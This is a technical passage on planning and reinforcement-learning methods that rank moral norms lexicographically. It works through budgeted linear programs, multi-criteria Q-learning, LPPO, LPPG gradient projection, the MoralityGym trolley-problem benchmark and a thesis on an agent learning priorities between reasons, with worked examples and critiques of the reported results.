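The budget now constrains the first program too, so one should first check that some policy reaches the goal within it. If one does, each program's optimal solution satisfies the constraints of the next. The values $V_i^*$ become the best that the agent can attain within its budget, and cost itself can be the last objective, to break ties. The budget limits only the expected cost from the initial state, as the definition of the Multi-Moral SSP requires.

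The robot that could cross a private garden for 4 or use the public road for 12 illustrates the effect. Let it minimise expected trespasses on a budget of 10. If it crosses the garden with probability $q$, it must satisfy

$$4q + 12(1-q) \le 10,$$

so $q$ must be at least 0.25. The robot trespasses on one trip in four, whereas without randomness it would trespass on every trip. With a budget of 11.99, it trespasses on one trip in 800. The sudden change that made a shortfall of 0.01 so damaging has gone. On every lawful trip, however, the robot still spends 12 and exceeds its budget.

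### Which moral theories fit

These linear programs suit theories that score each step with a number and compare expected totals, such as expected utility, the expected number of thefts, or a sum of violations weighted by seriousness. For these theories, the programs take time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while the sets of policies that MPlan keeps can grow exponentially. The programs can also handle a horizon by treating each pair of a state and a time as a state.

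An absolute ban is not additive, but the programs can still handle it with one extra check. When the series reaches the ban, the program minimises the expected number of violations. If the minimum is zero, some policy keeps the ban, and all later programs require zero violations. If it is above zero, every remaining policy breaks the ban, so the ban cannot separate them and the series moves on to the next theory. In the garden example, the minimum is 0.25, so the ban ranks crossing the garden every time no worse than any other remaining policy. Slack makes no sense for an absolute ban, because any chance of a violation breaks it.

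Some theories of fairness are also better suited to a linear program than to a backward calculation. A linear program optimises the whole policy at once, whereas a backward calculation may discard too early a continuation that would even out the harm to Hal and Carla. To minimise the greater of the two neighbours' expected harms, one adds a variable $z$, requires each person's expected harm to be at most $z$, and minimises $z$. But this equalises only their expected harms. If the theory requires the harms they actually suffer to be equal, the state must record those harms, just as it must record the worst cost so far.

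A series of programs cannot handle theories of equal rank. It needs an order, so one would have to put one theory first or merge the two into a weighted sum, which requires the exchange rate that a ranking was meant to avoid. The programs also cannot compute non-acceptability. If all the ranks differ, however, hypothetical retrospection selects the lexicographic winner anyway. The series finds that winner with far less computation, provided that the theories meet these conditions and the agent may randomise whenever a budget or slack makes it worthwhile.

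## Learning to follow ranked norms

MPlan and the linear programs both require known probabilities, such as the 0.6 probability that Hal dies within the hour if he waits. When these probabilities are unknown, an agent can use reinforcement learning to find a policy by trial and error.

Q-learning, the method that found the ethical policy in the public civility game, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what the agent has just observed:

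$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and Hal's estimate for waiting in the second hour is −5. If he waits and dies, the estimate falls to 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−10) = −5.5. If he survives, it rises to −4.5. The estimate settles at the true value of −6 over many runs if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Hal would have to die many times to learn this, so an agent like him would have to train in a simulator.

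### Ranking what the agent has learned

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, extended Q-learning to rewards with several ranked components. Their algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each component and learns the first in the ordinary way. When it updates the second, it maximizes only over the actions in the next state that are best on the first. Maximizing over all actions would include future gains that the agent could obtain only by sacrificing the higher-ranked objective.

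Gábor and colleagues use the example of Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it eats from one, a thief may take the other, so an ass that cares most about guarding the food never moves and starves. They rank eating first but give no credit for food beyond what the ass needs to survive. All policies that keep it alive then tie on eating, and the best of them is the one that loses the fewest plates to the thief. The Bellman equation cannot handle this cap, or threshold, exactly, and they acknowledge that their approximation may miss the best policy.

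They tested a related algorithm on noughts and crosses, where the learner's first aim was not to lose and its second was to finish quickly. After training against a random opponent, it avoided defeat in every reachable final position, compared with 74 per cent for a learner with only the first aim. Its wins took 3.28 moves on average instead of 4.19. But the second aim helped mainly because it made untried moves look attractive. When the simpler learner used a standard exploration method, it did about as well.

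Learned values tie exactly even less often than known probabilities do, because two actions with the same risk of theft may have estimates of 0.199 and 0.201. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) therefore add a tolerance $\tau$, which works like the local slack in lexicographic value iteration. The 1998 algorithm is the special case in which $\tau$ is zero.

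Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite problem under several conditions. One is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the forbidden ones. They state that they promise a safe policy only at the end of learning, not during it. Another condition is that $\tau$ be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. Read literally, this excludes every problem in which two actions tie, and so every problem in which a lower objective matters. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap. Nobody knows that gap in advance, but for any $\tau$ the eventual loss on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, the same bound that Wray and colleagues derived for local slack.

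Comparing actions one by one is impractical when there are very many, as for a robot that can turn its wheels by any angle. The usual alternative is a policy gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network policy in the direction that raises the expected reward. Skalse and colleagues improve each objective on the condition that no higher-ranked one falls more than $\tau$ below the level it has reached. They enforce this condition with a penalty that grows while the policy violates it and shrinks while the policy meets it. They combined this scheme with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and called the result LPPO.

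Skalse and colleagues gave their lexicographic learners a cost to minimise first and a reward to maximise second. On most tasks these learners compared well with methods that keep the cost below a fixed limit, and nobody had to know beforehand what level of safety was attainable. The exception was a simulated car at a busy intersection. No algorithm learned to collide less often than a car that acted at random, but they all learned to reach the destination more often. The researchers say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" in such a case. If the first objective is moral, this is the wrong way to fail. When a car still collides as often as a random one, a strict priority on avoiding collisions justifies getting better at arriving only if no safer policy exists, and failing to find a safer policy does not show that there is none.

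### Projecting each update

The tolerance and penalty in LPPO must be tuned to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge or repeated trials. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs no such tuning. It controls the direction of every update instead of limiting how far a higher-priority objective may fall.

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the expected reward on objective $i$, and let its gradient $g_i$ be the direction in which a change of parameters raises $J_i$ fastest. A small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $d$ changes $J_i$ by about $\alpha\, g_i \cdot d$. To a first approximation, then, the step does objective $i$ no harm if $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$. Among the directions that harm none of the $M$ objectives, the method takes the one closest to the gradient of the lowest:

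$$\min_d \lVert d - g_M \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, M.$$

Suppose the courier robot's policy has two parameters, its caution near people and its skill at choosing routes. Safety ranks first and improves with caution, so $g_1 = (1, 0)$. Speed ranks second and improves with less caution and better routes, so $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Following $g_2$ would make the robot less safe, because $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -1$. Removing the component of $g_2$ along $g_1$ leaves $d = (0, 1)$, which improves the robot's route choices without changing its caution.

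With more than two objectives, correcting a gradient for each higher-ranked objective in turn can produce an update that worsens the objective it was meant to improve. Suppose the gradients, in order of rank, are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−4, −2). Correcting the third for the first gives (0, −2), and correcting that for the second gives (1, −1), which harms neither of the higher objectives but makes the third worse. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's projection algorithm, which stores what each correction removed and adds it back before repeating that correction. Successive rounds approach the right answer, which here is (0, 0) because every other direction harms at least one of the three objectives. With three objectives, this took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18 or more for general-purpose solvers, but with a hundred it was no longer faster.

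Projection alone protects the higher objectives but does not necessarily improve them, so a robot that starts out reckless may stay reckless. Learning also stops if the gradients conflict completely, as in the last example. Qiu and colleagues therefore add what they call subproblem exploration. Before each update, the algorithm draws a random number $N$ between 1 and $M$, ignores the objectives ranked below $N$, and takes the harmless direction closest to $g_N$. If that direction is zero, it reduces $N$ by one and tries again. When $N$ is 1, the update follows the gradient of the top objective, even if this harms the others.

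Qiu and colleagues prove convergence for steps no larger than

$$\alpha \le \min_i \frac{2\, g_i \cdot d}{L_i \lVert d \rVert^2},$$

where $L_i$ measures how quickly the gradient of objective $i$ can change. But whenever the projection has had to correct for a higher objective, it usually leaves $g_i \cdot d = 0$ for that objective, as it did for the robot's safety. The bound is then zero. The proof thus allows no step at all in the very cases where objectives conflict, and any real step may cost the higher objective a little. The protection also vanishes at the best attainable value of $J_1$, because $g_1$ is zero there and every direction passes the test. Later updates can repair the damage, so one would expect such an agent to hover near the optimum for the top objective without settling on it.

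### Navigation and walking

In the main tests, an agent crossed a square map to a goal behind an obstacle. Staying on the map ranked first, avoiding the obstacle second and reaching the goal third. The table gives average scores for ten training runs of a million steps each. LPA is an earlier projection method by Tercan and Prabhu that needs a threshold for each objective.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
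|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG, no subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to go around the obstacle. The others started heading for the goal early in training and kept doing so. In a second test with two goals, the full method was again the only one to complete every task. When Qiu and colleagues swapped the ranks of the goals, the agent changed its route to match. Without subproblem exploration, the method scored 604 on the lower-ranked goal and only 199 on the higher-ranked one.

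A strict ranking would order the methods differently, though. Staying on the map earns one point per step for up to a hundred steps, and leaving it ends the run, so LPPG's average of 98 means that its agent sometimes left. The three other methods scored 100 on this top objective, so a strict ranking would place them all above LPPG. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to random exploration that had not yet died away, which is plausible. But LPPG comes out ahead only under a threshold that counts 98 as good enough.

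The same thing happened when a simulated humanoid learned to walk, with staying upright ranked above moving forward and moving forward above saving effort. Ordinary PPO, which used a weighted sum of the three, scored 571 on staying upright, and LPPG scored 543. At 5 points per step, PPO lasted about 114 steps before a fall and LPPG about 109. LPPG scored much higher on moving forward (108 against 62) and used less effort. The difference in staying upright is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be chance, but Qiu and colleagues attribute it to their method spending only part of its training on the top objective.

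LPPG solves the tuning problem. Qiu and colleagues set every allowance for loss to zero in all of their tests, whereas LPA tended to stop improving lower objectives because a suitable threshold is hard to find. The size of LPPG's advantage depends on how well they tuned the rival methods, which are sensitive to tuning. None of the objectives was a moral one. An absolute ban would not work as an objective in LPPG, because a policy that explores at random gives forbidden actions some probability, so every policy breaks the ban throughout training and there is no gradient to follow. The designer would have to use the probability of a violation as the objective instead.

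### A benchmark for ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 98 small grid worlds, based on the trolley problem, for testing whether learning agents respect moral rankings. The agent can move, pull levers that switch the track, and push people, animals or robots. Its own task is to reach a certain square, for which it receives a reward of 100.

A norm in this framework has four parts: a label for a pattern of behaviour or an outcome, a function $\rho$ that measures from 0 to 1 how far a policy shows that pattern, a force, and a direction, which makes the pattern either prescribed or prohibited. A policy's score on the norm, $M$, is $\rho$ if the pattern is prescribed and $1 - \rho$ if it is prohibited. Sorting norms by force gives a "morality chain". Only the order of the forces matters, as with the ranks in the Multi-Moral MDP, but here every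 norm must have a different force. Rosen and colleagues note that this excludes tragic dilemmas, in which conflicting norms are equally strong.

The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on the norms. The lowest norm has weight $w_k = 1$, and the others follow from the bottom up:

$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big).$$

The constant $\beta$ is the smallest difference on a norm that the designer considers significant. With two norms and $\beta = 0.01$, the lower-ranked norm has weight 1 and the higher-ranked norm has weight (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200.

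In one dilemma, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with three people on it, or push one bystander in its way. One norm prohibits personally causing harm, and the other prohibits deaths, which it measures as a fraction of five. The scores for the three choices, calculated from these definitions, are:

| Choice | No personal harm | Few deaths | Score if personal harm ranks first | Score if deaths rank first |
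|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch the track | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both columns put the choices in the right lexicographic order. In general, though, a large weight only approximates that order, because the lower norm can still outweigh a small enough gap on the upper norm. Here, improving the lower norm from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the weighted sum, the same as a gap of 0.005 on the upper norm (200 × 0.005 = 1), so it can outweigh any smaller gap. For example, a policy that never causes personal harm and scores 0 on deaths gets 200/201 = 0.9950. One that causes personal harm in 4 runs out of 1,000 and scores 1 on deaths gets (199.2 + 1)/201 = 0.9960, and so ranks higher.

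Rosen and colleagues intend something like this, since they chose $\beta$ to mark differences too small to matter. It also fits how they measure scores. By default they estimate each score from 100 runs, so the smallest difference they can observe on a yes-or-no norm is 0.01. A policy that pushes somebody once in 1,000 runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of a perfect score over those 100 runs.

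The weights multiply with each rank, so three norms have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1, and the highest of six has a weight of about 20 billion. Such a score, reported to three decimal places, therefore gives almost no information about any norm except the first one relevant to the dilemma. Separate scores for each norm are needed to see whether an agent respected the others, and Rosen and colleagues report those as well.

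A badly designed single score can even reverse a ranking. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using a reward that it calls lexicographic. If an idea meets at least four of the five primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward also counts the four secondary criteria. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5, while one that meets only three of them but all four secondary criteria earns 7.

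### How the baselines did

Rosen and colleagues tested four learning methods, with three training runs each, and an agent that acted at random. Plain PPO was trained only on the task reward. "Shaped" PPO was trained on the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost, which is calculated from the same weights as the score. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian come from safe reinforcement learning. They treat each dilemma as a constrained problem, here with a limit of zero on the expected moral cost.

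They used four chains. The simplest minimises harm to humans, then animals, then robots. Another, called "dual-process", puts a ban on personal harm before each of these norms. The remaining two insert a norm against harm to the agent itself. The table shows selected scores, averaged over different versions of each dilemma.

| Dilemma and chain | CPO | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Shaped PPO | Random |
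|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, minimise harm | 0.890 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Largest switch problem, minimise harm | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Push or switch, dual-process | 0.704 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.931 | 0.467 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, dual-process with agent harm | 0.849 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

Shaped PPO had the highest score in all fourteen combinations of dilemma and chain that Rosen and colleagues report. They conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail when norms conflict, and that agents need more principled ways to make ethical decisions.

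The results support the first claim only with a qualification. In the dilemma with the bystander, no policy has a moral cost of zero, because pushing him breaks one norm and not pushing him leaves at least three people dead. The two safe-learning methods therefore had a limit they could not meet, and their behavior then depends on details that have little to do with the ranking. A limit set at the best attainable cost would have been a fairer test. Shaped PPO did not have this problem, and it trained on nearly the same quantity the benchmark measures.

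Its success is also weak evidence that the agent follows lower norms. If the moral cost is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the appendix suggests, shaped PPO loses about 50 points of reward for breaking the upper of two norms, but the whole range of the lower norm is worth only 50/201, or about 0.25. Switching the track to save two of the five people is then worth 0.1. Each step subtracts 1 point according to the main text and 0.1 according to the appendix, so even at the lower figure, one extra step to reach the lever would cancel the benefit. This agrees with the finding that shaped PPO and CPO did well on the highest norms, often at the expense of lower ones.

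The random agent's 0.955 in the last row has a similar explanation. In every version of that dilemma, the highest relevant norm prohibits the agent from personally causing harm. The random agent seldom pushes anyone, so it nearly always complies, as would an agent that stood still.

Rosen and colleagues remark that lexicographic reinforcement learning has had little benchmarking, but their comparison includes no lexicographic learner. Running LPPO or LPPG, the most obvious candidates, on these problems would show whether learning with separate objectives does better than learning with a single cost.

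Results on these grids may not carry over well to other settings. The experiments use eleven track layouts with different mixtures of people, animals and robots. The trolleys follow fixed paths, so the agent never has to weigh a small chance of violating a high norm against a large benefit, which is where strict priorities are hardest to defend. The environment also reports each violation as it happens, whereas a hospital robot would have to recognise for itself that it had put someone in danger. A poor score on these simple problems is therefore more informative than a good one, since an agent that ignores a clear ranking here is unlikely to respect it where the facts are uncertain.

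### Priorities between reasons

In all of these methods, the designer supplies the ranking and a reward for each norm. Lisa Dargasz's 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that learns the priorities, which rank reasons instead of rewards.

The agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about and sometimes fall into the river, where they soon drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent may also push someone in if it collides with them on the bridge. There are two default rules. If a person is in the water, the agent ought to rescue them. If a person is on the bridge, the agent ought not to push them off. A priority between the rules matters only when the agent cannot satisfy both.

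At first the agent has no such rules and only delivers its package. When it walks past a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the corresponding rule. It learns priorities in the same way, from the judge's verdicts on cases of conflict. It uses trial and error only afterwards, to learn how to do what it has concluded it ought to do. A neural network learns to carry out rescues, while a method called shielding blocks actions that would violate a prohibition. The shield can work from the start of training, whereas a penalty can teach the agent only after the agent has incurred it.

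In Dargasz's first experiments, the prototype learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. She also compared it with an agent trained in an ethical environment, the approach behind ethical embedding, and regards the results as promising. She claims that the prototype's rules have the advantage of applying wherever the same morally relevant facts recur, whereas the weight in ethical embedding is specific to one environment. The judge in these experiments was a program with fixed rules, so they show that an agent can recover a set of priorities from verdicts that follow them consistently. Human judges may be less consistent.

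Because the agent cannot yet consider expected outcomes, it avoids paralysis over remote risks but cannot tell a likely rescue from a hopeless one. If the judge had taught it to put rescue first, it would push a person off the bridge to reach someone in the water, whatever the chance of arriving in time. Dargasz suggests that this choice could be morally justifiable, given sound reasoning. But the person it pushed into the water would then need rescuing too, and the agent could not work out beforehand whether it could manage both rescues.
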